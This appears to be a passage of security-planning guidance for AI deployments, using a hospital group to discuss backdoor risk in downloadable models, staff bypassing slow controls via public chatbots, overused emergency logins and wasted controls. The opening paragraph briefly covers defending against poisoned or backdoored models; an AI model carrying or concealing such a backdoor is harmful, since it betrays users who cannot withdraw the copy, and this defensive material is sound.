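Poisoning matters more to a developer that releases its model for download, because it can't withdraw a backdoored model from thousands of users' computers. It should spend its money on checking data, searching the finished model for backdoors and signing the files so that users can recognise a tampered copy. It also needs strong logins for the few people who can publish a release. If it also runs a paid service, it needs to protect customers' questions as any other provider would.

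### Signs of a bad choice

The clearest warning sign is staff working around the controls. If the hospital's model becomes too slow, doctors may paste patients' notes into a public chatbot on their phones. If a tenth of the group's requests went to public chatbots, 3,000 a day would bypass its controls. The official system would also run faster and report fewer alerts, so its figures would seem to improve. A sudden fall in use at one clinic is a reason to visit and ask why.

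Frequent exceptions are another sign. If nurses use the emergency login every day, the ordinary one is too slow for their work, and an intruder who uses the emergency login will no longer stand out.

Some controls defend against an attack that the system doesn't face. The hospital group would waste £30,000 a year if it made its model's answers vaguer to stop rivals from copying the model, because rivals can't query it. To find such controls, a manager can ask the person responsible for each one which attacker it stops and what that attacker would otherwise gain. The group should also question its choice of controls if it has bought encrypted hardware while former employees can still log in.

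Someone who chooses a product before estimating the probabilities can make almost any control pass the test. The group should therefore write down its estimates before it asks for prices, and at each review compare them with the attacks and false alarms recorded since.
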